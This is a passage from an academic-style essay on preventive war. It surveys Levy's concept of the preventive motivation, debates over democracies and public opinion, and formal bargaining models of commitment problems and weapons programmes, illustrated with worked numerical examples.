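Levy objects that such broad definitions make it harder to tell which fear caused a war. The objection is persuasive because the fears should lead to different behaviour. A government worried about its rival's army should be content with anything that keeps that army small, including a quiet agreement. A government worried about prestige may find a quiet agreement useless, because it needs other states to see it prevail. A government trying to rescue an international order may want its defeated opponent to remain strong enough to help uphold the settlement. Calling all three wars preventive and then looking for the conditions that produce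 them would mix cases with different causes.

Schroeder still has a fair point about consistency. Levy defines the motive by what leaders perceive and fear, so it can seem arbitrary to exclude leaders who reasoned the same way about a different danger. The broader term "better-now-than-later logic" solves most of this problem because it can cover Schroeder's wars, while "preventive" is kept for fears about military power. The fears will often overlap, since a state that loses prestige may also lose allies, and with them some of its military strength.

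### Other ways of stopping decline

Levy also limits the methods that count as preventive war. In a note to the 2011 article, he groups covert action with arms building, alliances and the other alternatives to preventive war. All of them have the same aim, but he reserves the term "preventive war" for "forceful military responses to military threats".

Building arms and forming alliances are different from attacking, but they can make an attack possible. Israel sought French weapons to offset Egypt's purchases, and those weapons later helped it fight. A declining state might normally use powerful partners to deter its rival, but Israel's agreement with Britain and France was a plan for war. A historian therefore cannot assume that a government seeking arms or allies has rejected the preventive option.

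Covert action is harder to separate from preventive war. A government that wants to destroy a rival's weapons plant could send aircraft, have intelligence officers plant a bomb, or damage the machinery through its computers, and all three could set the programme back equally. Levy counts Israel's 2007 attack in Syria as a preventive strike, although Israel did not publicly acknowledge it for more than a decade, so secrecy cannot be the difference. The remaining criterion is military force, which clearly includes the aircraft and probably excludes the computer attack. The planted bomb uses force, but it is doubtful whether that force is military. Sabotaging a rival's AI project would raise the same problem.

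Researchers studying the causes of war have a practical reason to treat covert action separately. A government that cannot prove who sabotaged its plant, or can pretend not to know, may find it easier to avoid retaliating than one whose plant was bombed by an identifiable air force. But a study of the preventive motivation itself should include sabotage, because a government may resort to it out of the same fear that leads another to send bombers. A researcher who counted only military attacks would underestimate how often governments act on that fear.

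## What makes the preventive motivation stronger or weaker?

In 1987 Levy proposed that the strength of the preventive motivation depends on leaders' expectations about how fast their state will lose military power relative to the rival, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely they are to win a war now at an acceptable cost. He also thought it would vary with leaders' willingness to take risks, the military's political influence, and domestic troubles that threaten the government's hold on power.

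### The four expectations

The preventive motivation is stronger when a state expects to fall further behind its rival, because a rival with a bigger advantage could demand more in exchange for peace and would probably win a later war more decisively. Levy therefore expects a complete power transition to create a stronger motive than a shift that only narrows the gap.

The faster a state declines, the less time its leaders have to try alternatives to war. Suppose two rivals are each on course to become a fifth stronger than the declining state, one in four years and the other in twenty. The first leaves much less time to rearm, find allies or settle disputes. In his 2011 article Levy added that leaders seldom know how far a rival will rise, so they may guess from how fast it is rising. They can badly overestimate the eventual strength of a country that industrialises late, since it may grow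 very fast for a decade and then slow down.

The third expectation is the probability of a later war. Helmuth von Moltke the elder, the Prussian chief of staff, argued for preventive action against France in 1867 and against Russia in 1887. Levy has no doubt that Moltke's belief that war was inevitable contributed to this advice. A limited strike carries fewer risks than a full war, so leaders may be willing to order one even if they are less convinced that war is inevitable.

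The effect of each expectation depends on the others. A government that is sure of a later war has no reason to fight it sooner unless it also expects to decline. Even a steep decline gives it little to fear if it expects neither war nor threats from the rival. And a war that leaders expect to lose would not help them, however frightened they are.

Weak states may have the most to fear, but they seldom act on the preventive motive because, if a stronger rival is pulling further ahead, they would probably lose a war now as well as later. Levy names Japan in 1941 as an important exception. Copeland argues that Japanese leaders expected economic and military decline because trade restrictions would cut Japan off from resources it badly needed, and that they attacked the United States as the lesser of two evils.

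An overwhelmingly strong state loses little by waiting, because if it could easily defeat a small but growing rival today, it can probably still do so next year. Levy concluded that, for a given degree of expected decline, a better chance of victory strengthens the preventive motive only within a limited range. Unless the weaker rival is about to cross a critical military threshold, the motive should peak between overwhelming superiority and parity, when a state still has a useful lead but expects to lose it.

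This also limits how much military technology matters. When weapons favour the attacker, an immediate war looks easier to win. But that advantage makes the most difference between evenly matched armies, and Levy thought the preventive motive was weakest in those conditions.

Leaders who expect to win must still consider the consequences. Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death", and he said he could not foresee the future well enough to know that a war was coming. In the Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), Silverstone argues that attackers often succeed on the battlefield but leave the rival more hostile and eager for revenge. In 2,500 years, he found only two preventive attacks that did not lead to such an escalation against the attacker: Rome's destruction of Carthage and Israel's strike on Syria in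 2007. Many of these rivals were already hostile, so we can't tell from his count how much of the later violence the attacks caused. Leaders who expect this kind of escalation should still feel less tempted to attack.

### What kind of shift, and what else can leaders do?

Levy expects leaders to fear a permanent shift in power more than a temporary one. British leaders in the mid-1930s thought Germany's growing advantage would be temporary, and Levy considers this the critical reason for their policy of appeasement. If they were right, an early war would have come at the worst time for Britain, because its position would improve later.

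Leaders can keep putting off a decision about a rival's gradual growth, but a step-level shift gives them a deadline. A railway or a weapons plant, for example, has an expected completion date, after which an attack will be harder or less useful. Before going to war in 1904, Japan feared that Russia would complete the trans-Siberian railway, enlarge its Far Eastern fleet, and fortify Port Arthur, its naval base in Manchuria, all at about the same time.

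The kind of power also matters, and two governments can fear different things about the same rival. In the mid-1930s France worried most about the German army, while Britain worried about attack from the air. A single measure of German power would miss this difference, so Levy wanted statistical studies to use several.

Leaders' beliefs about the rival's intentions can strengthen or weaken the motive even if the shift in power stays the same. Much of the motive depends on this judgement, which leaders can't easily check. Silverstone told the Carnegie Council that intelligence agencies are good at discovering what weapons a state is building but have much more difficulty learning what its leaders will do with them.

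The motive weakens if a state has other ways to protect itself, such as alliances, arms purchases or an economic recovery. It strengthens if the state lacks them, as it did when Israel failed to buy comparable weapons after the Czech arms deal of 1955.

Other countries can strengthen or weaken the preventive motivation. A promise of support improves the chance of winning now but may also make waiting safer. Great powers also tend to align against the leading state, so if a dominant state attacks a rising one, others may help the victim. The main exception Levy allows is a challenger whose revolutionary ideology threatens other governments at home, as France's did in 1792. He also cites the historian Alfred Vagts, who thought that a coalition could not easily fight a preventive war and that such wars were essentially the work of a single autocratic power, acting alone or dominating its allies.

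Levy lists a narrower set of questions for leaders considering a limited strike: whether it would destroy enough, how the target would respond, and how soon the target could rebuild. If the target could recover within a few years, the benefit may be too brief to justify the risk. A strike might also deter other potential challengers or lead them to arm faster. Levy noted in 2011 that no one had yet investigated when each happens.

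### Are two-power systems more dangerous?

Copeland argues that a shift in power is more likely to lead to preventive war when two states are far stronger than all the others (a bipolar system) than when there are several great powers (a multipolar system).

Levy reports two reasons why the preventive motivation would be weaker in a system with several great powers than in a bipolar one, which has only two. With several great powers, a declining state has a better chance of finding allies who can help it deter the rival later. Fighting is also riskier for it, because a war weakens the attacker as well as the target, and a third great power that stayed out could then threaten them both. In a bipolar system, no third state is strong enough to do this.

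The argument about allies is hard to reconcile with Levy's own doubts about alliances. If great powers hesitate to entrust their long-term security to allies, having more potential allies should not reassure them much. The argument about third powers doesn't have this problem, since a state can fear its neighbours without trusting any of them.

The historical record is little help in testing Copeland's claim, partly because there have been very few two-power systems to compare. Japan in 1904 and Germany in 1914 went to war in a world of several great powers, while the two superpowers of the Cold War never fought each other directly. These cases are weak evidence against Copeland because his claim is about comparable shifts in power, and nuclear weapons would have made a war between the superpowers far more destructive than the earlier wars.

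### Why would leaders gamble?

Levy used prospect theory to explain why leaders of declining states might gamble on a preventive war. The theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options.

In the experiments Levy cites, people choose between a certain outcome and a lottery. For example, they might choose between a certain loss of £100 and an even chance of losing £250 or nothing. People generally choose the lottery in such cases, even though its average loss is higher, at £125. When the choice is between gains, they prefer the certain outcome. Levy used this second finding to argue that a rising state should wait.

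Psychologists explain these results partly by the extra weight people give to nearly certain outcomes. People also judge outcomes as gains or losses from their current position, and they mind losses more than gains. Someone who prefers A to B will pay more to keep A than they would pay to get A if they started with B.

A declining state's leaders may resemble the participant facing the £100 loss. If they see their present power as normal and think decline is almost certain, war gives them a chance of losing nothing. They might take that chance even if they expected to do worse on average by fighting. Levy cites Japan's attack on the United States as a good example of such risk-taking.

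These results are difficult to apply to governments. Participants know the odds, whereas leaders must guess them, and Levy thought uncertainty was more important than calculable risk in international politics. Decline is also rarely as certain as the £100 loss. The rival's growth may stall or its government may change, so waiting is a gamble too. We can't infer much about a choice between two gambles from an experiment that compares a gamble with a certain loss.

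The same theory can also predict that leaders will wait. War brings immediate losses of life and money, while the later danger might never arrive. Leaders who see the choice this way should prefer the uncertain loss from waiting to the certain loss from fighting. A historian therefore needs evidence of how leaders saw their options that is independent of what they decided. Otherwise, the historian could explain any reckless decision by saying that the leaders must have felt they were losing.

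Even Japan's decision to attack may not need a psychological explanation. In the notes to *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, Schweller cites Scott Sagan's argument that the decision was rational in terms of expected utility, meaning that the leaders chose the option they believed had the best average outcome. If Japan's alternatives were bad enough, leaders with an ordinary attitude to risk might also have attacked.

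Bernard Brodie, one of the first American nuclear strategists, doubted that politicians would behave like the gamblers in the experiments. In 1973 he wrote that a readiness to stake everything now for a speculative gain in the distant future was "normally most uncharacteristic of politicians". A leader who starts a war must answer for it if it goes badly, while the harm from waiting may fall on a successor.

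Levy thought preventive war might be more appealing than Brodie suggested. He pointed to evidence that political leaders take excessive risks to keep what they have, and that in crises they often conclude that every option is bad. He also cited his research with Philip Streich on how people value the future. People discount future gains more heavily than future losses. For instance, someone might treat a gain of 100 in ten years as a gain of 40 today, but a loss of 100 in ten years as a loss of 60 today. Brodie described the benefit of preventive war as a gain, but for a declining state it is mostly an avoided loss, which should count for more.

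This answers only part of Brodie's argument. The research concerns losses that people expect to suffer themselves, and a politician may care much less about a loss that will arrive under someone else's government. Brodie is probably right about secure leaders who face a distant danger. His argument is weaker when leaders expect the loss within a few years, as Germany's did in 1914.

Levy also accepts that a leader's worldview, personality and appetite for risk often affect how the leader weighs these uncertainties, but he warns that these factors are hard to measure even in a single case. Jonathan Renshon has studied their influence. Measuring them is harder still when a cabinet decides, since its members may disagree about what the state is losing.

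### Generals and insecure governments

Historians have long held that domestic politics plays a large part in causing wars. Levy (1988) observed in *Domestic Politics and War* that most political scientists played it down and that none of the leading theories of war included it.

Levy expected the preventive motivation to be stronger where the military has more political influence, because military organisations tend to prefer offensive plans and a preventive war requires one. Germany is his main example. He recounts that Bismarck blocked several military demands for preventive war, and that the army gradually gained influence after Bismarck left office in 1890. German governments still rejected military pressure for war in the crises of 1905, 1909 and 1912. By 1914 the pressure was much stronger, and political leaders who knew little about military planning tended to defer to the generals.

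That sequence fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't isolate the effect of military influence. Russia was also much more threatening in 1914 than in 1905, when it had just lost a war to Japan. Civilian leaders might have become more willing to fight for that reason, even if the generals had gained no influence. Officers may also disagree among themselves. Vagts thought that younger officers in both Germany and Austria were the most eager for preventive war.

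Insecurity at home can strengthen the preventive motive by weakening the army. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff before the First World War, feared that conflict between the empire's nationalities was dividing its forces. He expected the army would soon refuse to fight for the Germans and Magyars who dominated the state, and he asked whether it would be better to settle an inevitable conflict early. This is preventive reasoning in Levy's sense, although the decline came from inside the empire.

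Leaders may also want a war because it would unite the country behind them. Scholars call this the scapegoat motive, and it can arise even when no foreign rival is rising. Levy expected it to appear often alongside the preventive motive, because economic decline can both weaken an army and discredit a government. The historian Volker Berghahn described Germany's ruling elites as haunted by "impending internal chaos and external defeat". When leaders have both fears, it is very hard to tell which matters more.

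Domestic opposition can also restrain leaders. Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, insisted that Russia mobilise first, partly because he believed that the Social Democrats would vote money only for a defensive war against Russia. The opposition influenced how Germany entered the war but did not keep it out.

### Do democracies fight preventive wars?

Schweller thought that democratic politics would normally stop a preventive war, and in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* he claimed that no democracy had ever started one. Silverstone divides the argument into two parts, one about the burden on citizens and the other about morality. Citizens fund wars with their taxes and lose their lives in them, so they are reluctant to fight over a danger that may never materialise. A leader who fights anyway can't prove afterwards that a worse war would have followed, so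 voters give the leader little credit for foresight. Citizens also think it is wrong to kill large numbers of people merely because their own future safety might require it.

Institutions give these objections force. A legislature can refuse to authorise the war, and public debate makes secret planning difficult. Vagts called the case for preventive action "basically aristocratic", because elites had usually discussed it in secret councils.

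Schweller expected public opinion and democratic institutions to work against preventive wars on strong opponents, but not on weak ones. He also didn't think that every autocracy attacks its rising rivals. Napoleon III's France, for example, did not intervene in 1866 to stop the Austro-Prussian War from producing a stronger Germany. Schweller argued that declining democracies seek an accommodation, form defensive alliances or build up their own forces, depending on the challenger's form of government.

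He supported this with a survey of past wars and several detailed cases. According to Silverstone, Schweller found that non-democratic states had started every preventive war by a great power, from Sparta's war against Athens to Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. His cases also included democracies that held back. President Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators, and in 1950 he dismissed the head of the Air War College, Major General Orvil Anderson, for advocating one in public.

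Another of Schweller's cases was the Rhineland crisis of March 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the part of western Germany that the Versailles treaty had demilitarised. Britain and France did not respond with force. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, later wrote that "literally nobody" in Britain was prepared to use force. Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister, said that even calling for rearmament would have cost him an election.

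Public opinion is only one possible explanation for this restraint. In the Carnegie Council interview, Silverstone says the French government was willing to push the German troops back if Britain supported it politically, but British leaders refused because they thought an attack would guarantee another great war. On this account, strategic concerns held back a democracy that was ready to act. The historian Stephen Schuker argues that Germany was already stronger than Britain and France combined, in which case even a dictator might have stayed out. Williamson Murray disagrees, and thinks the Allies could have won as late as 1938.

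The American case has a similar weakness. Silverstone notes that in 1948 the United States had about 50 atomic bombs, roughly half of what its war plan required, so its restraint doesn't show that moral objections would have prevented an attack that looked easy.

There are also few cases. In the last 150 years, democratic great powers have faced perhaps four major rising rivals: the United States (as a rival to Britain), Germany, the Soviet Union and China. If autocracies attacked in one of every five such situations and democracies behaved no differently, there would still be a 41 per cent chance of seeing no attack in four cases. The absence of attacks is therefore weak evidence that democracy caused the restraint.

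Levy (2008), in *Preventive War and Democratic Politics*, replied that the absolute claim that no democracy has ever started a preventive war was too strong. Levy's cases elsewhere include Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 and the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. Iraq was far weaker than the United States, so neither war contradicts the version of Schweller's claim that applies only to strong opponents. Egypt was a much more serious opponent for Israel, so the 1956 attack is a better counterexample to the absolute claim, although Israel was not a great power and had Britain and France on its side.

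Democratic governments have considered preventive war. The five cases in Renshon's *Why Leaders Choose War* (2006) each involve at least one democracy. They are the Suez crisis, Israel's strike on Iraq, American thinking after the Second World War, the standoff between India and Pakistan, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Levy supports his milder claim, that democracies are only more constrained, by citing strong evidence that democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after losing a war. He also suggests that elections may make them give less weight to the long-term harm of doing nothing. These are mostly reasons not to act on fear of a rising rival, and a democratic leader may feel that fear as strongly as a dictator would.

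### What Americans think of preventive war

If public morality restrains democracies, we would expect voters to object to preventive war. Brodie thought Americans would support bold action only if they were very angry or very frightened, and that a sudden rise in an adversary's strength would not frighten them enough. Silverstone tested this kind of claim in a national survey in November 2003, about eight months after the invasion of Iraq.

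He first asked about the general principle. Seventy-six per cent agreed that the United States should not attack states that pose no imminent threat, and 18 per cent disagreed. When he then asked about a more specific danger, a country developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, 50 per cent supported using force and 43 per cent opposed it. When he named Iran as the country suspected of developing nuclear weapons, 47 per cent supported force and 43 per cent opposed it.

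Many respondents must have accepted the principle and then supported an exception to it. People can consistently believe in a general rule and still think that some weapons are too dangerous to tolerate. A leader who can point to a particular weapon in a particular country therefore faces much less resistance than Schweller's argument implies. Silverstone concluded that Americans have no general norm against preventive war, although a substantial minority consider it illegitimate. In the 2002 debate on Iraq, 22 per cent of senators and 23 per cent of representatives explicitly rejected preventive war on moral grounds, and nearly all of them were liberals.

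Party and ideology predicted people's answers better than anything else. Conservatives and Republicans supported force by very large margins, liberals and Democrats opposed it by equally large margins, and moderates were divided. A Republican president had just invaded Iraq, so some respondents may have been expressing confidence in him or distrust of him as much as a view about preventive war. The survey can't show whether the two parties would have changed sides under a Democratic president.

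Opinion about preventive war also changes over time, and leaders help to change it. Silverstone told the Carnegie Council in 2019 that preventive war had become politically acceptable in the United States only since the 1990s. He found no case since then in which the public or Congress had demanded an attack that the president was not already promoting. The Clinton administration deliberated almost entirely out of public view about striking North Korea's nuclear facilities in 1994, and George W. Bush had to persuade the country to support the war in Iraq.

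## Why might war now seem better than a settlement?

Leaders who fear decline have to compare a war today with a future that may or may not bring one. Suppose, for illustration, that winning a dispute is worth 100 to a state, losing it is worth 0, and any war does the state 20 worth of damage. It has a 70 per cent chance of winning now, so war now is worth 50 on average (70 per cent of 100, minus 20). If it waits, its chance falls to 40 per cent, and a later war would be worth only 20. If no war comes, it will have less bargaining leverage than today, and suppose the peace it gets is worth 60.

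If the chance of a later war is 10 per cent, waiting is worth 56 on average, compared with 50 for war now, so the state should wait. At 25 per cent, the two options are worth the same. Above that, the state does better by fighting at once.

The threshold depends heavily on how good the later peace would be. If that peace is worth 80 instead of 60, war now is the better choice only when the chance of a later war exceeds 50 per cent. But if war would also lower the rival's payoff by 20, the rival could expect 40 from fighting later and only 20 from a peace worth 80 to the declining state. Such a peace is therefore plausible only if the rival chooses not to press its advantage, which is one reason leaders' beliefs about a rival's intentions matter so much.

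A state might also choose war now even if a later war were impossible. In this example, war now would be better if the later peace were worth only 45. That raises the question of why the two sides don't agree on better terms today and keep to them.

### Why can't the rising state buy peace?

In the example, the two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting. The rival has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war now, so it expects a war to leave it with 10. Together the two states expect only 60 from war. A settlement that gave 70 to the declining state and 30 to its rival would leave each of them 20 better off than war.

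A settlement that both sides prefer to war should nearly always exist, because war is destructive. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders would ever fail to reach one. One of his answers is that leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. In his example, two states dispute $100, and war would cost each of them $20. If both are certain they would win, neither will accept less than $80, so no division satisfies them both.

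His other answer is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other. A rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, so it may be unable to promise enough to keep the peace today. A simplified version of Fearon's model makes this precise. The numbers are again illustrative, and the assumptions are as follows:

- Two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, for ever. Each values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff this year (a "discount factor" of 0.9), so the whole prize for ever is worth 10 today.
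- Each year the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war.
- A war settles the matter for good. The winner takes the whole prize from then on, and each side pays a cost of 0.5.
- The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning this year. If there is no war, its chance drops to 40 per cent next year and stays there. Nothing short of war can change this.
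- Both states know all these numbers and care only about their average payoff.
- Nobody can enforce a promise about future divisions.

War this year is worth 6.5 to the declining state (70 per cent of 10, minus 0.5). The value of peace depends partly on what the declining state can get next year, when war will be worth only 3.5 to it (40 per cent of 10, minus 0.5). The rising state knows this, so it will offer a division worth exactly 3.5, and the declining state will accept because it can't do better by fighting.

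To make up for this, the rising state can offer at most the entire prize this year. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15 to the declining state. War is worth 6.5, so the declining state fights.

War leaves both states worse off than a lasting agreement would. If they could agree to give the declining state 70 per cent of the prize every year, the deal would be worth 7 to it and 3 to its rival, compared with 6.5 and 2.5 from war. But next year the rising state could demand 65 per cent for itself instead of 30, and the declining state would give in. The declining state can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe its rival's promise to keep to 30 per cent.

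Fearon's condition for war is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where δ is the discount factor, c is the declining state's cost of war, and p₁ and p₂ are the *rising* state's chances of winning before and after the shift. In this example, the left side is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.24 and the right side is 0.005, so the condition is met by a wide margin. With the other values unchanged, peace becomes possible only if the declining state's later chance of winning stays above about 66 per cent.

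### How much depends on the assumptions?

The rising state makes all the offers in this version, so after the shift it keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) describes a version in which the declining state makes the offers. With the same numbers, the declining state would give the rising state only the 5.5 it could get by fighting and keep 4.5 for itself. Peace would then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05 to the declining state. That is less than 6.5, so war still follows, but peace would now require the declining state's later odds of winning to stay above only about 56 per cent.

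The cost of war is a weaker deterrent when the rising state makes the offers. A higher cost makes fighting now less attractive, but it also lets the rising state offer less next year. The cost would have to rise from 0.5 to 6, more than half the value of the whole prize, before the declining state preferred peace. When the declining state makes the offers, a cost of about 1.3 to each side is enough. Real negotiations presumably fall between these extremes, so neither model gives a reliable threshold.

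The speed of the shift matters even more. Suppose the declining state's odds still fall from 70 to 40 per cent, but by 3 percentage points a year over ten years. Concessions can now prevent war, even with the rising state making the offers. It would have to give the declining state 92 per cent of the prize in the first year, falling to 65 per cent in the tenth. After that, 35 per cent would be enough. Each year's loss of power is small enough for that year's concession to make up for it.

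Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the "bargaining surplus", the value that both sides together would save by not fighting. This rule supports Levy's expectation that fast declines are more dangerous than slow ones, though for a different reason. In Powell's model, fast declines are dangerous because a rising state can concede only a limited amount in a year.

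Powell found the same mechanism in preemption. If striking first brings a big advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival a chance to strike first, which effectively shifts power to that rival. A large enough advantage can leave no settlement that both sides would honor, even if neither state is growing faster than the other.

The calculations so far treat peace as free, but a state may have to spend heavily on its army to deter a rival. Powell argues that a state may prefer to fight if deterring the rival for ever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. In the example, spending a tenth of the prize on deterrence every year would cost 1 in total, twice as much as the war. This reason for war can apply even if the rival isn't rising. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, makes a similar argument and uses the expense of arming to explain the Iraq War.

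### Fearing the peace

In Fearon's model the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. If it did not attack, no war would follow the shift in power, because the declining state would give in. In the opening example, by contrast, the decision depended entirely on the chance of a later war. The fear in Fearon's model corresponds to the loss of leverage that Levy put first among the consequences of decline.

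Fearon interpreted the 1991 war over Kuwait in this way. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled so much oil that it could have extracted a great deal from countries that relied on that oil, even though it would not have invaded the United States. It would have had this power whatever Saddam Hussein intended at the time.

Fearon's account of 1914 is similar. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which Austrian and German leaders thought would threaten Austria-Hungary's stability. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but Fearon thought such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, so he concluded that the preventive logic made them much more willing to risk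 war but probably didn't cause the war by itself. This is a weaker claim than Levy's about the German decision.

A rising state could try to solve the problem by giving away some of the sources of its strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A power that gained territory sometimes let others gain some too, which reduced their reasons to attack it. This is harder to do when the states are already arguing about territory that matters militarily. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they didn't trust him not to use the islands to press for more.

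Such concessions need not end in war. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which territory affects military strength. If each small concession changes the balance only slightly, the weakening state keeps conceding and never fights. War becomes possible when giving up a single piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, abruptly changes the odds of winning. Powell calculated that if fighting destroys a tenth of the prize, the chance of winning must shift by at least about 11 percentage points to make war certain, so even in theory many strategic hills and rivers are not worth a war.

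### When the rival chooses to become stronger

In these models of a rising state, power mostly shifts by itself, as when one economy grows faster than another. But a state can also become stronger by building weapons, which it can choose not to do. Debs and Monteiro (2014) studied this kind of shift in *Known Unknowns*.

If the declining state can see its rival start to invest in a programme that would make the rival stronger, and would rather fight than let the programme succeed, it can threaten to attack. The rival then doesn't invest, because it would pay for the programme and be attacked before becoming stronger, so there is no war. A preventive war can therefore happen only if the declining state is uncertain about what its rival is doing.

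An example with invented numbers, based on their formulas, shows how uncertainty leads to war. Suppose the rival spends 8 on a secret weapons programme that, if it succeeds, transfers 40 from the declining state to the rival. A preventive war would leave the declining state 10 worse off than peace. If the declining state has at most a modest chance of detecting the programme early, the rival is tempted to arm. The declining state knows this, so it may attack even if it has seen no sign of a programme. It should be willing to attack once it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that the rival is arming, because a 25 per cent chance of losing 40 is an expected loss of 10, the same as the loss from war.

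In the model, each side has to act unpredictably. If the rival never armed, the declining state would have no reason to attack, and the rival could then arm safely. If the declining state detects half of all secret programmes, for example, the rival arms 40 per cent of the time, and the declining state attacks 60 per cent of the time when it has detected nothing. War breaks out in 68 per cent of cases, and in more than half of these wars the rival wasn't arming.

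If the chance of detection rises to 70 per cent, war breaks out in 58 per cent of cases and only about a quarter of the wars are mistaken. Above 80 per cent, arming is no longer worthwhile, so there is no programme and no war. Debs and Monteiro proved the general result that, within the range where war can happen, better detection makes preventive war less likely and makes a smaller share of such wars mistaken. The figures here illustrate that result and are not estimates of how often states fight.

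This does not contradict Fearon's finding that war can happen without any uncertainty, because a government can cancel a weapons programme to avoid being attacked but can do little about the growth of its population. The threat of preventive war must also be credible. If the war would harm the declining state more than the shift in power would, the rival can arm openly and the declining state will accept it.

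Powell warns against attributing every war to uncertainty. In the 1930s, Britain didn't know how far Hitler's ambitions went and made concessions partly in the hope of satisfying him. It became more willing to fight as it became surer that he could not be satisfied on terms it would accept. Learning more about a rival can therefore make war more likely, particularly when the rival's demands turn out to be unacceptable.

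### Watching a weapons programme

A declining state may know that a rival is trying to build a weapon but not when it will succeed. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, modelled this uncertainty by giving the rival some chance of obtaining a new military technology in each period.

We can apply their condition for war to the earlier numbers, which gave the declining state a 70 per cent chance of winning before the rival gets the weapon and 40 per cent afterwards. Their costs of war are spread over time, so we replace the single cost of 0.5 with 0.05 a year for each side. The declining state then prefers war only if the rival has more than about a 19 per cent chance of getting the weapon each year. If the chance is 10 per cent, the rising state can avoid war by letting the declining state have the whole prize until the weapon arrives, because that will probably take several years.

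The chance of success usually grows as a rival's programme advances. Bas and Coe found that a declining state may then delay war, and its losses, until the rival seems close to success. But the rival may finish early, so a state that never attacked may have been willing to fight and missed its chance. A historian who looked only at the outcome would wrongly conclude that its leaders had no preventive motive or had rejected war on principle.

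The rival has good reason to hide its progress, because a declining state that could follow every step would know when the weapon was about to arrive and could attack just before. If the declining state can see very little, an attack may never seem urgent. The effect of secrecy depends on what is secret. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the declining state doesn't know whether a programme exists, and better information reduces the risk of war. In Bas and Coe's model, it knows about the programme but not its progress, and better information could help it choose when to attack. The difference arises partly because Bas and Coe assumed that the rival could not be persuaded to stop.

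*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) relaxes that assumption. The rival now chooses whether to invest, and the other state gets imperfect evidence of its progress. Without a deal to stop the programme, the other state again waits until the weapon seems imminent. Because of chance, the rival sometimes acquires weapons unexpectedly, suspected progress causes repeated crises, and the other state may start a war by mistake. Coe adds in his dissertation that a state may invest in a programme partly to obtain a better deal for giving it up. It may reject an early offer because it expects a more generous one after making some progress.

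Bas and Coe also concluded that efforts to improve monitoring may sometimes encourage states to seek nuclear weapons. Something similar happens in the invented example of the secret programme. When detection improves from 50 to 70 per cent, the rival arms about 53 per cent of the time instead of 40, because the declining state is now less likely to attack when it sees nothing, which makes an undetected programme safer. War still becomes less frequent.

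Bas and Coe's earlier model also brings back fear of a later war as a reason to fight now. In Fearon's model, only one state ever rises, and the danger of war passes once it has risen. In Bas and Coe's, either state can get a new weapon first, and it might then attack to stop the other from catching up. Leaders who expect this have reason to fight before anyone has the weapon, as Levy had argued without a formal model.

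Bas and Coe illustrate the spread of weapons with the Musket Wars among the Maori of New Zealand in the early nineteenth century. European ships brought guns to some tribes before others, and those tribes tried to destroy or enslave the ones without guns. Bas and Coe argue that the armed tribes attacked preventively, since another ship might arm their enemies at any time. But the armed tribes could also have attacked because they expected to win, and the order of events fits either explanation.

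### Comparing the models with Levy's concept

The commitment problem explains why a rational leader who expects to decline might reject a settlement. Levy's preventive motivation covers more cases, because leaders can feel it even if they are wrong about the decline. In the first model, a state whose odds would fall only to 68 per cent should settle, but it will fight if its leaders think the odds will fall to 40 per cent. The rival could tell them they are wrong, but they have little reason to believe it, because a rival that was about to become much stronger would say the same thing. Fearon thought the interaction between preventive fears and private information was an important subject for future research.

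The models also reduce power to a single chance of winning, which leaves out Levy's distinctions between kinds of power. Even if every kind affects that chance, as a modeller could reply, leaders have to estimate it from railways, aircraft and factories, and they are most likely to disagree about that estimate.

Powell adds domestic politics to these models by dividing one state into two factions that compete for power. Suppose the faction in office gets 80 per cent of whatever the state has, and its opponents get the rest. A settlement would give the state 50, but the government would have only an even chance of staying in office. A war would give the state an even chance of winning 90 and otherwise leave it with nothing, but victory would raise the government's chance of staying in office to 90 per cent. On average, the war is worth 45 to the state, less than the settlement, but it is worth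 about 33 to the government's faction, compared with 25 from the settlement. The government therefore prefers war even though a settlement would be better for the country. It is afraid of losing power at home, so Levy would not count this as a preventive motive unless the government also feared a rising rival.

A liking for risk does not by itself rule out a settlement, because two states that liked risk could draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the damage of fighting. But Powell points out that nobody could make the loser accept the result.

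But leaders with different attitudes to risk may choose differently when faced with the same numbers. In the example that opened this section, war now and waiting are both worth 50 on average if the chance of a later war is 25 per cent. War now gives the state a 70 per cent chance of victory, worth 80, and a 30 per cent chance of defeat, worth minus 20. Waiting gives it a 75 per cent chance of peace, worth 60, a 10 per cent chance of victory and a 15 per cent chance of defeat. A leader who mainly wants to avoid defeat should wait, but one who regards even the peaceful outcome of 60 as an unacceptable loss may prefer to fight now.

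## Does a closing window lead to war?

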